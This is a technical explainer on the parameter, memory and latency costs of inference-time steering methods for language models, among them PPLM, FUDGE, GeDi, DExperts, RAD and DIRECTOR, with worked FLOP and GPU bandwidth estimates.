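# The cost of steering language models at inference time: added parameters and latency

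## How a language model generates text and what steering adds

Steering a language model at inference time means changing what it writes as it generates, so that the text has a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment or freedom from insults. The model's weights stay the same. Developers like this because retraining a large model is expensive, and because they can turn steering on for one request and off for the next. But steering adds computation at every token. The extra work may be running a classifier, a second language model, or another pass of the same model with a different prompt. Researchers usually report parameter count and latency relative to the unmodified model, or base model, which counts as 1×.

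### Generating one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, takes the tokens so far and produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, learned in training), has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it produces 32,000 logits per step. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many systems draw only from the top-k candidates, the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model.

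The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step. A 200-token answer takes about 200 forward passes, which must run in order because each one needs the token before it. Speculative decoding partly avoids this limit. A procedure that needs less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* puts the speedup at up to a factor of two.

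Taken literally, the procedure would reprocess the entire text at every step. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, offer a way out. Their attention layers compare the newest token with two sets of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values, and those numbers do not change once the network has computed them. So the software stores them in a key-value cache and passes only the newest token through the network. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All About Transformer Inference*, gives the size of the cache as

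2 × bytes per number × head dimension × key-value heads × layers × tokens.

For LLaMA 2-13B, the key-value cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, compared with 26 GB for the weights. Newer models have fewer key-value heads and so smaller caches, but each text being generated still needs its own. An extra model that runs alongside the base model also needs its own cache, or it has to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

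### Steering as Bayes' rule

Most steering methods start from the same piece of probability theory. The aim is to sample from p(text | attribute), the distribution of texts that have the attribute. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the missing factor, p(attribute), is the same for every text and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The base model supplies p(text). The other factor comes from a discriminator, a model that estimates how likely a text or partial text is to have the attribute. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) both set out the problem this way.

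The rule also works token by token. Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the wanted attribute is positive sentiment, and there are only three candidates for the next token. The numbers here are invented.

| Next token | Base model | Discriminator | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| superb | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

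Without steering, the base model would choose "dull" half the time. After multiplication and rescaling, "superb" becomes the most likely choice. Programs usually do the multiplication by adding the logarithms of the multipliers to the logits, which is equivalent. A strength setting scales the added term, and setting it to zero restores the base model's distribution.

This toy case shows two difficulties. First, the discriminator has to score unfinished text. "The film was long" could still turn into praise, so a useful score has to predict how the finished text will turn out. For this reason, Deng and Raffel train their scoring model on every prefix of each example. Second, scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation. The toy case had only three candidates, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands at every step. To avoid scoring them all, some methods score only the top-k candidates,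 some compare the logits of expert models trained on wanted and unwanted text, and some use gradients to adjust the base model's internal state.

### What a method can add

Published costs come in several units, and a method can look cheap in one and expensive in another.

- Trained parameters are the weights someone has to train in order to steer.
- Parameters held in memory are all the extra weights that must be loaded during generation, whoever trained them.
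- Cache memory is the space for additional stored keys and values. It grows with the length of the text and the number of texts in progress.
- FLOPs per token count arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions.
- Latency is the time a user waits, per token or per response.
- Lost throughput is the fall in tokens per second across all the requests a machine serves together.

Parameter overhead can mean either the parameters trained or the extra parameters held in memory, and the two numbers often differ enormously. Dathathri and colleagues report training about 1,000 parameters per attribute for their classifier version, next to a base model of 345 million. That count fairly describes the training effort but not the running time, because their method also runs extra forward and backward passes through the base model. An off-the-shelf second language model needs no new training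 but may add billions of weights. A cost ratio, the cost of steered generation divided by that of the base model, is also ambiguous. It can be measured in FLOPs or in time, and the two ratios often differ.

### Counting the arithmetic

FLOPs are the easiest of these to calculate. A forward pass uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. A backward pass, which computes gradients, needs about 4N, so both passes together need about 6N.

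The approximation leaves out the work of comparing the new token with earlier ones. Deng and Raffel give the fuller expression as 2N × (1 + n / 12d), where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the network. Their texts stayed under 50 tokens, so for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with d = 4,096, the correction is about a tenth of a percent and can safely be ignored. At 8,192 tokens it would be a sixth. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

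### Why the arithmetic is rarely what the user waits for

Before a chip can multiply by a weight, it has to fetch that weight from memory. When a model is generating one text for one user, fetching the weights takes far longer than multiplying by them.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model occupies 14 GB. NVIDIA gives the SXM version of the chip a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second figure assumes sparsity, a format in which half the weights are zero, and NVIDIA (2024) notes in the chip's datasheet that the rate halves without it. That leaves about 989 trillion for an ordinary model. So, for each token:

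- reading the weights takes 14 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 4.2 milliseconds;
- the arithmetic takes 14 billion ÷ 989 trillion per second, or about 0.014 milliseconds.

Reading the weights takes nearly 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units would be busy for about a third of one percent of the time. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of text generation on different chips, similarly found utilization of 1% or less at low batch sizes. Generation in this state is memory-limited. The time an extra model adds then depends mainly on how many more bytes must be read, while extra arithmetic on weights already fetched adds almost no time.

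Real systems take longer than the 4.2-millisecond minimum. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Qwen-2.5-7B on an H100 generating a single text. Each token took 14.83 milliseconds, against a calculated minimum of 3.93. Part of the gap arises because a forward pass is a long series of small programs, called kernels, which the processor has to launch one after another. When Chen recorded the series and replayed it as a unit, the time fell to 11.78 milliseconds. That is still three times the minimum, so launch overhead can't explain the whole gap. On the L4, a GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, the same change gained only 3%, because the chip was already waiting on memory.

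*Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) identifies further causes of delay. Each kernel must wait for the slowest part of the previous one to finish, then for its own first data to arrive. The paper studies a model with 1.24 billion parameters, whose forward pass takes about a hundred kernels. When running this model, two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of an H100's bandwidth. Merging the whole pass into one kernel raised that to 78%.

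These pauses slow small models the most, which matters for steering because the added model is often small. GPT-2 Small, which Deng and Raffel use for scoring, has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Reading them at 16 bits on an H100 would take about 0.07 milliseconds. Spector and colleagues assume seven kernels per layer and a loss of 5 microseconds at each for their own model. With those figures, the pauses in GPT-2 Small would add up to 0.42 milliseconds, six times the reading time. This is a rough estimate, but a model with under 2% of the base model's parameters can clearly take more than 2% of the base model's time.

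Software also makes a large difference. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.27 milliseconds per token for Llama-3-8B running under vLLM on an H100 variant with slightly faster memory. That is close to a third of Chen's time for a model of similar size. Tests of a steering method in plain research code may therefore compare it with a base model that runs slowly.

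### What changes when many users share the machine

A server can advance many texts in the same forward pass, as a batch. It reads the weights once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each text added. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the time per token, for short texts on a single device, as whichever is larger:

- (bytes per weight × N) ÷ memory bandwidth, or
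- (2N × batch size) ÷ arithmetic speed.

The two are equal at a batch size of about 295 for the H100 in the example. Above that batch size, generation is compute-limited and every extra FLOP adds time. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the threshold at 240 for Google's TPU v5e chip. The H100's successor has a similar threshold of about 281, based on the specifications listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

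Well below the threshold, batching raises throughput much more than it lengthens each step. When Chen went from one text to four on the H100, each step took 25% longer and throughput rose 3.2-fold. Siavashi and colleagues found that processing 32 texts together cut machine time per token for Llama-3-8B from 5.50 to 1.52 milliseconds. During the main matrix multiplications, the arithmetic pipelines were about 10% busy with one text and 52% busy with 32. The larger batch therefore leaves less of the spare capacity that lets extra arithmetic add almost no time for a lone user.

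Few servers reach the threshold, because the caches fill the GPU's memory first. *PipeMax* (2026), which describes a system for running models on cheaper GPUs, gives the example of Qwen3-32B with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens each, whose caches alone need about 133 GB. An H100 SXM has 80 GB of memory.

Steering uses some of the same GPU memory. By Chen's figures, Mistral-7B occupies 14.5 GB, and its cache for an 8,192-token text takes 1.07 GB. An 80 GB card could then hold about 60 such texts at once, ignoring working memory. Adding a second model of the same size, with its own caches, reduces that number to about 23. A test that runs one text at a time would not show this loss. Deng and Raffel list a milder version among the limitations of their method, in which tracking and copying cached results takes up GPU memory and lowers throughput.

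### Kinds of evidence

The most common evidence on the overhead of steering comes from calculations based on the algorithm, which count passes through the model, parameters or FLOPs. Readers can check these counts without a GPU. The counts leave out kernel launches, memory traffic and inefficient code, so they are more useful for ranking methods by arithmetic than for predicting latency. Measured generation times include these effects, so each result is specific to the chip, batch size and program used.

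Added parameters and latency don't show whether steering is worth its overhead. Comparisons of control quality help to judge that by testing how often steered text has the intended attribute and how well it still reads. Some companies have also reported the overhead of steering in systems with real users. These reports can show that one operator found the overhead acceptable under its own traffic, but outsiders can seldom repeat the measurement.

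## Calculated cost of running extra models at each token

Later work on steering often uses five methods published between 2019 and 2023 as reference points: PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and RAD. PPLM backpropagates gradients through the base model. The other four run a separate, usually smaller model and use its output to adjust the base model's logits.

If a base model has N parameters and a helper model with h parameters runs r times per token, generating each token takes 1 + r × h / N times as many FLOPs as using the base model alone. Most of the differences between the methods are due to r and h.

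### PPLM: changing the cache by gradient

PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Model, is the method of Dathathri and colleagues. It works on the key-value cache. Everything a transformer carries forward from earlier tokens sits in that cache, so changing the stored keys and values changes the text that follows. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model normally and keeps the resulting next-token distribution.
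2. It runs the base model with the cache H + ΔH, where ΔH starts at zero, and computes log p(attribute | H + ΔH).
3. It runs a backward pass to find g, the gradient of that quantity with respect to ΔH, and takes a small step uphill: ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ. Here α is the step size and γ sets how strongly the gradient's length is normalized.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made m updates. Dathathri and colleagues use 3 to 10.
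5. It runs the base model again with the altered cache, blends the result with the distribution from step 1, and draws a token.

The normal distribution from step 1 keeps the text readable. The gradient includes a penalty for moving the altered distribution far from it, and the final distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two. Without these constraints, the updates soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but reads unnaturally.

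The attribute model is tiny. For topics it can be a list of words with no trained parameters, and p(attribute) is the total probability the base model gives to those words. For sentiment it is a single layer on top of the base model's averaged hidden states. That layer has one weight per hidden dimension plus a bias, which accounts for the roughly 1,000 trained parameters per attribute. On GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, the count is 1,281.

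At running time, step 1 is one forward pass and step 5 is another. Each update takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which together count as three. The total is therefore

3m + 2 forward-pass equivalents per token,

which gives 11 for three updates and 32 for ten. Dathathri and colleagues give no such formula. It comes from counting the passes in their algorithm, and it is rough.

The formula gives too low a cost for the sentiment classifier. The classifier needs the hidden state that follows the next token, before that token is chosen, so each update also feeds a probability-weighted average of the possible next tokens through the network. Counting this look-ahead pass and its gradient raises the total to as much as 6m + 2, or 62 for ten updates.

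The formula may overestimate the compute needed for word lists. A backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes when it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. PPLM never changes the weights, so a program can skip their gradients, and the backward pass then takes roughly as much compute as one forward pass. This lowers the total to 2m + 2, or 22 for ten updates. A program can also save one pass by reusing step 1 for the first update, since ΔH is still zero.

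Some settings change the cost much more. Dathathri and colleagues sometimes stop the updates after 20 tokens, because strong steering otherwise makes the model repeat the target words. In a 100-token text with ten updates per token, this would lower the average from 32 passes per token to about 7. They also sometimes generate several samples and keep the one that the attribute model scores highest, which multiplies the cost by the number of samples.

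PPLM also adds memory, almost none of it for parameters. If it updates the whole history, ΔH and its gradient are each as large as the cache. For LLaMA 2-13B at 8,192 tokens, where the cache takes 6.7 GB, the two would take another 13.4 GB. The updates can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the previous one.

### FUDGE: one classifier run per candidate

A cheaper plan is to leave the base model's internals alone and work only on its logits. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply Bayes' rule to each token in turn:

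P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | text so far + next token) × P(next token | text so far).

The discriminator here is a small classifier that predicts how the finished text will turn out, so it can favour a word because of the words likely to follow it. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, where the topic is space, the steered model writes about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" is not on the list of space words, but it makes "Earth" more likely a few words later.

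The classifier takes the candidate token as part of its input, so it has to run once for each candidate. Because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Yang and Klein score only the 200 that the base model rates most probable, so r is 200.

With r that large, even a very small classifier can add a lot of computation. Yang and Klein use LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token. Their LSTMs have three layers, each 300 numbers wide. If the inputs are the same width, each LSTM has about 2.2 million weights, plus a table of word vectors that requires no multiplication. One update takes about 4.3 million FLOPs, so 200 updates take 0.86 billion. GPT-2 Medium, the base model in their poetry and topic experiments, takes about 0.6 billion per token. A classifier with less than 1% of the base model's parameters would therefore raise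 the total FLOPs per token to 2.4 times the base model's. With a 65-billion-parameter base model, the same classifier would add 0.7%.

That estimate assumes a one-way LSTM, which can save its summary of the text so far and extend it by one token for each candidate. For rhyme and for topic, Yang and Klein use two-way LSTMs, which also process the text from right to left. The right-to-left half starts at the candidate, so its work can't be reused across candidates, and the program has to process the whole text 200 times. For a 50-token text, this takes roughly 32 billion FLOPs per generated token, more than fifty times what a GPT-2 Medium forward pass needs. However, chips handle 200 short, identical jobs well in parallel, and Yang and Klein still found FUDGE many times faster than PPLM.

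Scoring fewer candidates reduces the computation at each token. Yang and Klein tried 100, 200 and 400 candidates on the topic task, where they count how many distinct topic-related words, from a list held back from the steering, appear in each text. The averages were 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, so halving the classifier's work from their usual setting of 200 lost some control, and doubling it gained little. Controlling more attributes also adds computation. For rhyming couplets, the program runs three classifiers, one each for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

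### GeDi: scoring the whole vocabulary in two passes

Scoring every token in the vocabulary instead of the top 200 would take an impractical amount of computation with an ordinary classifier. A one-way transformer classifier can cache the text so far, but each possible next token is a different input, so GPT-2's vocabulary requires 50,257 passes. A two-way classifier such as BERT must also reprocess the entire text on every pass, because each new token changes the internal states of all the earlier ones.

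A language model has the opposite shape. The candidate tokens are its outputs, and one pass gives a probability for every one of them. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use this by making a language model do the classifying. They train a helper on labelled text with the label at the front, such as "positive" or "negative". During generation, they run the helper twice on the same text, once with the wanted label c and once with the opposite label c̄. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a text belongs to the wanted class:

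P(c | text) = P(c) P(text | c) / [P(c) P(text | c) + P(c̄) P(text | c̄)].

Suppose the two labels start out equally likely and the text so far fits both equally well. If the positive run gives "superb" a probability of 4% and the negative run gives it 1%, the chance that a text continuing with "superb" is positive is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. If both runs give "cinematic" 3%, the result is 50%, and steering neither favors nor penalizes the word. Vocabulary that both labels share therefore cancels out, so a helper trained on film reviews doesn't make all the output read like a film review.

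P(text | c) is a product over all the tokens, but the program has the factors from previous steps, so it computes only the newest one. Krause and colleagues then raise the class probability to a power greater than 1 and multiply it into the base model's distribution. They also discard tokens with a low class probability, within limits. All of this is elementwise arithmetic on lists as long as the vocabulary, which takes very little computation compared with a forward pass.

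The helper model needs two passes per token (r = 2), while the one-way classifier needs 50,257, about 25,000 times as many. In Krause and colleagues' experiments, the helper has 345 million parameters and the base model, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion. Based on these parameter counts, generating a token with the helper takes about 1.46 times as many FLOPs as with GPT2-XL alone.

The parameters held in memory rise by less, to 1.23×, because both runs use the same helper. A chip can read the helper's weights once and process both runs as a batch of two, but each run needs its own cache. All 345 million of the helper's parameters are trained, compared with a thousand for PPLM.

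With more than two classes, the simplest extension runs the helper model once per class. Krause and colleagues need only two passes for any number of topics, because they reduce the choice to true or false for a single topic. For example, the helper's input starts with "true science" in one pass and "false science" in the other.

### DExperts: adding the difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skip the class probability. They fine-tune one language model on wanted text, the expert, and another on unwanted text, the anti-expert. Both run alongside the base model, and the program draws from

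softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the base model's figure for each token by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescales. If the expert gives "superb" 4% and the anti-expert gives it 1%, the ratio is 4. With α = 2, the value that Liu and colleagues use against toxicity, the multiplier is 16. The ratio concerns only the next token, so there is no running product to maintain.

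The program first cuts the base model's distribution down to its most likely tokens, to keep the experts from raising the probability of nonsensical tokens. All other tokens stay at zero, whatever the experts' logits are.

The number of passes is the same as in GeDi, but the expert and the anti-expert are separate models, and each takes up its own memory. Liu and colleagues tried three sizes of expert and anti-expert with GPT-2 Large. The ratios below are calculated from the models' sizes, with the same approximation for FLOPs that Deng and Raffel used.

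| Helpers beside GPT-2 Large | Cost ratio in FLOPs | Parameters in memory, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-2 Small (124 million each) | 1.24× | 1.32× |
| Two GPT-2 Medium (355 million each) | 1.85× | 1.92× |
| Two GPT-2 Large (774 million each) | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| One GPT-2 Large, anti-expert only | 2.0× | 2.0× |

In the last row, the base model also serves as the expert, and the formula becomes softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). This removes one forward pass and one training run, but Liu and colleagues found that the text became less fluent and less diverse. A single GPT-2 Medium used as in GeDi would require the same FLOPs as the second row but raise memory to only 1.46×.

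The helper models in GeDi and DExperts need only the text so far, so they can run at the same time as the base model, on another chip if necessary. FLOP counts don't reflect this practical advantage over FUDGE and RAD, whose helper models can't start until the base model has produced its list of candidates.

### RAD: a reward model with a cache

Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) scores candidates one at a time, as FUDGE does, but uses a unidirectional transformer as the scorer. Deng and Raffel replace GPT-2 Small's output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the model to give each text a reward between 0 and 1. At each step, RAD takes the k most probable tokens, appends each to the text, and computes their rewards ρ. It then samples from softmax(z + βρ), where z is the candidates' logits and β sets the steering strength. This multiplies the probability of a candidate with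 reward 0.9, relative to one with reward 0.1, by e^(0.8β), which is nearly 3,000 at β = 10.

With its own key-value cache, the reward model processes only one new token per candidate. For k = 20 candidates and a text of 100 tokens, it processes 20 × 100 = 2,000 tokens in all, compared with 20 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 101,000 without a cache. Deng and Raffel write this as a reduction from O(km²) to O(km), where m is the length of the text, not the number of updates as in PPLM.

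The factor of k remains, and it also applies to memory if the program gives each candidate its own copy of the cache. At GPT-2 Small's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, one 16-bit copy takes 38 MB and twenty take 755 MB. Twenty copies are manageable for a model of this size but much less so for a larger one.

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) points out that the rewards RAD learns in practice have a simple structure, which suggests that a faster model could score all the tokens in one pass.

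### The published comparison

Deng and Raffel also compared the computation required by four of these methods. They estimate a model's size as N ≈ 12 × layers × width². GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of width 768, takes 0.17 billion FLOPs per token, GPT-2 Large takes 1.42 billion, and LLaMA 65B takes 128.85 billion. The total for RAD on GPT-2 Large is 20 × 0.17 + 1.42 ≈ 4.81 billion FLOPs per token, or 3.4 times that of the base model alone.

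| Method | Extra work per token | Extra FLOPs (billions) | Ratio on GPT-2 Large | Ratio on LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | One more forward pass and one backward pass of the base model | 4.2 on GPT-2 Large, 387 on LLaMA 65B | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | Two passes of GPT-2 Medium | 1.21 | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | Two passes of GPT-2 Large | 2.83 | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD | Twenty passes of GPT-2 Small | 3.40 | 3.4× | 1.03× |

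The table does not include FUDGE. The same method would give about 1.6× for its one-way classifier on GPT-2 Large and 1.01× on LLaMA 65B.

A helper of fixed size adds relatively less computation as the base model grows, while PPLM multiplies computation by the same factor at any size because its extra computation takes place in the base model. The "about 3%" that Deng and Raffel report for RAD applies to their largest model. The same calculation gives 26% for LLaMA 7B, 14% for LLaMA 13B and 5% for LLaMA 33B. The 3% figure also assumes k = 20. They ran many of their tests on GPT-2 Large with k = 50, where the ratio would be 7.0×, compared with 3.4× at k = 20.

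The PPLM row is the least realistic. Deng and Raffel count two forward passes and one backward pass per token, which amounts to a single update. Dathathri and colleagues use at least three updates, and Krause and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used ten when they ran PPLM for comparison. Ten updates would put PPLM at about 32×, eight times the table's figure. It would therefore be badly wrong to conclude from RAD's 3.4× and PPLM's 4.0× that the two need nearly the same computation on GPT-2 Large.

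A smaller omission is the output layer, which turns the network's final state into a logit for each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts it separately, as 2 × vocabulary × width. On GPT-2 Large, this adds about 9% to the computation in a forward pass. The helper models in GeDi and DExperts also need this layer, but RAD's reward model doesn't because it has a single output. Including the layer lowers RAD's figure from 3.4× to 3.2× and barely changes the other two. On LLaMA 65B, it makes no visible difference.

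### Are the 65B ratios about time?

Deng and Raffel calculated the 1%, 2% and 3% ratios for LLaMA 65B rather than timing them. All three are small, but the methods may well rank in a different order by how long a user waits for an answer.

At 16 bits, LLaMA 65B occupies 130 GB, so it needs at least two H100s. If they split the weights evenly and read them in parallel, each token takes at least 19 milliseconds. The pauses between kernels, at Spector and colleagues' rate, add about 3 milliseconds for 80 layers. Now add the helpers, each running on one of the same chips after the base model has finished:

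- RAD reads GPT-2 Small once for all 20 candidates. Reading and pauses take about 0.5 milliseconds, or 2% of the base model's time.
- GeDi reads GPT-2 Medium once for both labels, which takes about 1 millisecond, or 5%.
- DExperts reads two separate copies of GPT-2 Large, one after the other, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds, or 15%.

These estimates are rough because they apply one model's kernel counts to quite different models. By these estimates, RAD adds less delay than the other two methods even though it does the most arithmetic, because it uses weights that the chip has already fetched. DExperts does less arithmetic but uses far more weights, spread over many more layers. Running its two experts in parallel could hide most of their delay, but would require extra chips.

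### The vocabulary problem

There is a more basic objection to two of the 65B figures. GeDi and DExperts could not have run in that configuration at all.

GeDi and DExperts combine the base model's output with a helper's output token by token, so both models must use the same vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries and LLaMA's has 32,000, and entry number 500 is not the same piece of text in both. The expression z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) has no meaning when z has a different length and order from z⁺ and z⁻. Krause and colleagues require the base model and the helper to share a tokenization, meaning the same way of cutting text into tokens. Liu and colleagues define all their logits over a single vocabulary. The 1.01× figure for GeDi and the 1.02× figure for DExperts therefore assume a pairing that the published formulas don't allow. Deng and Raffel's experiments on LLaMA test only RAD.

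FUDGE nominally has the same requirement, since Yang and Klein specify a classifier that shares the base model's tokenization. But a 2-million-weight LSTM is easy to retrain for a new vocabulary, unlike a pretrained GPT-2.

RAD avoids the problem because its reward model scores text, so the program can convert each candidate back to text and retokenize it with GPT-2's tokenizer. Deng and Raffel ran it this way on four sizes of LLaMA, and it reduced toxicity, but less effectively than on GPT-2 Large. They suspect this is because the same string can become a different series of tokens in the two vocabularies, which would distort the scores. They suggest that the best reward model may be a smaller one from the base model's own family.

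The mismatch probably raises the cost as well. The O(km) count assumes that each candidate adds one token to the reward model's input. After retokenization, a LLaMA token may become two or three GPT-2 tokens. It may also merge with the characters before it, and then the program has to recompute the cached states for those characters. How often this happens depends on the text, so 1.03× is better read as a lower bound for RAD on LLaMA 65B.

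A reward model based on GPT-2 is also limited to 1,024 tokens, so it couldn't score a long conversation without dropping the start. Deng and Raffel never come near this limit because they generate at most 20 tokens from short prompts.

### Helpers from the same family

Suppose, then, that a developer follows the advice and takes helpers from the LLaMA family. The smallest model in Deng and Raffel's list is LLaMA 7B, at 12.89 billion FLOPs per token. For DExperts, two of these beside the 65B model cost

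(128.85 + 2 × 12.89) / 128.85 = 1.20× in FLOPs.

The overhead is therefore about 20% instead of 2%. The two experts also add 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB of memory at 16 bits each. Someone also has to train the experts, unless suitable ones already exist.

| Method, with 7B helpers beside LLaMA 65B | Cost ratio in FLOPs | Extra parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 1.10× | 7 billion |
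| DExperts | 1.20× | 14 billion |
| GeDi | 1.20× | 7 billion |
| RAD, k = 20 | 3.0× | 7 billion |

Extra models increase cache memory by a larger percentage than they increase FLOPs. LLaMA 65B stores about 2.6 MB of keys and values per token and LLaMA 7B stores about 0.5 MB, so two experts, or one GeDi helper run with two labels, add 40% to the cache of each text being generated. RAD adds 20% if the program keeps one cache for all 20 candidates, but if it keeps a separate copy for each, the copies together take four times as much memory as the base model's cache.

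The change increases RAD's compute the most because its reward model scores 20 candidates at each token. The delay a user would notice from its 3.0× compute depends on the load. With a single text in progress, the chip reads the reward model's 14 GB of weights once, in about 4 milliseconds, and applies them to all 20 candidates. This adds around 20% to the base model's 19 milliseconds. With 60 texts in progress, scoring the 1,200 candidates at each step takes about 15.5 trillion FLOPs, or 16 milliseconds on one H100 at full speed, and the overhead rises to about 80%. Both overhead figures leave out the caches and the pauses between kernels.

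A smaller helper model with a compatible vocabulary would avoid most of this overhead. To keep the overhead under 5% of LLaMA 65B's FLOPs, a helper that runs twice per token can have up to about 1.6 billion parameters, and one that runs twenty times can have only about 160 million. Newer model families often include a model with one or two billion parameters, which suits GeDi and DExperts quite well. Models as small as 160 million parameters are harder to find, so a developer who wants RAD's published ratio may have to pretrain the reward model.

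## Calculated cost of steering with the base model's own parts

A helper model takes up extra memory and needs a vocabulary that matches the base model's. A developer can avoid both problems by steering with the base model's final hidden state, its word embeddings, a second run of its weights, or its context window. The calculated overhead of these methods ranges from zero to a full extra forward pass per token.

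Most of the examples below use GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of width d = 1,280 and a vocabulary of V = 50,257. One forward pass, including the output layer, takes about 1.55 billion FLOPs per token.

### DIRECTOR: a second output layer

GeDi avoids FUDGE's many classifier runs by scoring the candidate tokens as outputs of a second language model. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) also scores the candidates as outputs, but without a second model.

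The last step of a language model is a multiplication by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by the row for "superb" gives the logit for "superb". DIRECTOR adds a second matrix of the same shape, called a classifier head. Its row for "superb", multiplied by the same hidden state and squeezed between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid function, estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute if "superb" comes next. One matrix multiplication therefore scores the whole vocabulary. The program then samples from

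P(token) ∝ P_LM(token) × P_class(token)^γ,

where γ sets the steering strength and γ = 0 turns the classifier off.

Such a head is awkward to train because only one of its 50,257 outputs gets a training signal at each position in a labelled text, the one for the token that actually comes next. Arora and colleagues tried pulling all the other outputs towards 0.5, which improved most of their results.

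For a vocabulary of V tokens and a model of width d, the head adds V × d parameters and 2 × V × d FLOPs per token. On GPT-2 Large that is 64 million parameters and 0.13 billion FLOPs, each 8.3% of the base model's total. On LLaMA 65B, which is much wider and deeper but has a smaller vocabulary, the head adds only 0.4%. The overhead doesn't always shrink in newer models, because vocabularies have grown. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so a second head would add about 7%.

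The standard version of DIRECTOR trains the head and the rest of the network together, so the trained parameters, which these figures leave out, include the entire base model. Setting γ to zero then gives a slightly different model from the original, and a developer who wants the original too has to store both. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that freezes the base model and trains only the head. This version takes less compute to train but gives less control. On a task that required safe answers to toxic messages, an independent classifier rated 77.5% of its answers as safe, compared with 90.3% for the standard version and 60.7% for the base model.

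The timings for both versions are from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot model with 400 million parameters. The second task in the table is to avoid contradicting earlier parts of a conversation. PACER is a variant of FUDGE that also reranks the finished candidates.

| Method | Safety task, seconds per response | Time ratio | Contradiction task, seconds per response | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.228 | 1.0× | 0.195 | 1.0× |
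| DIRECTOR | 0.316 | 1.4× | 0.190 | 1.0× |
| DIRECTOR, frozen base model | 0.523 | 2.3× | 0.238 | 1.2× |
| FUDGE | 1.988 | 8.7× | 7.347 | 38× |
| PACER | 3.726 | 16× | 7.561 | 39× |

The two DIRECTOR rows should be nearly equal, since both versions have the same layers and do the same arithmetic per token. The gap between 1.4× and 2.3× must have another cause, perhaps response length, because the times are per response, not per token. Any single DIRECTOR figure here is therefore only a rough guide, but this kind of noise is far too small to explain DIRECTOR's advantage over FUDGE and PACER.

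But the base model's layout makes FUDGE and PACER look especially slow. This version of BlenderBot processes the conversation once with 22 encoder layers, then writes its reply with only two decoder layers, so each generated token passes through roughly 30 million weights, not counting the output layer. The classifier for FUDGE and PACER has 300 million parameters and scores ten candidates per token. The time ratio would be much smaller if the same classifier were paired with a model that uses all its layers for every token, as GPT-2 does.

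### A distilled discriminator

A classifier head's input covers the text only up to the token before the candidate. Including the candidate should make the classifier more accurate, but the base model then has to run once per candidate to compute the hidden states. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, train a small network to predict the slower classifier's output. They call the pair the Gemini Discriminator (unrelated to Google's Gemini models).

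During training, the slow classifier scores the text from the hidden state h_i, which GPT-2 produces after reading token i. The fast classifier gets only the previous state h_{i−1} and the word embedding of token i, the vector GPT-2 uses to represent that token. Distillation trains the fast classifier to match the slow one by minimizing the squared difference between their scores. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, and of the two classifiers, only the fast one runs during generation.

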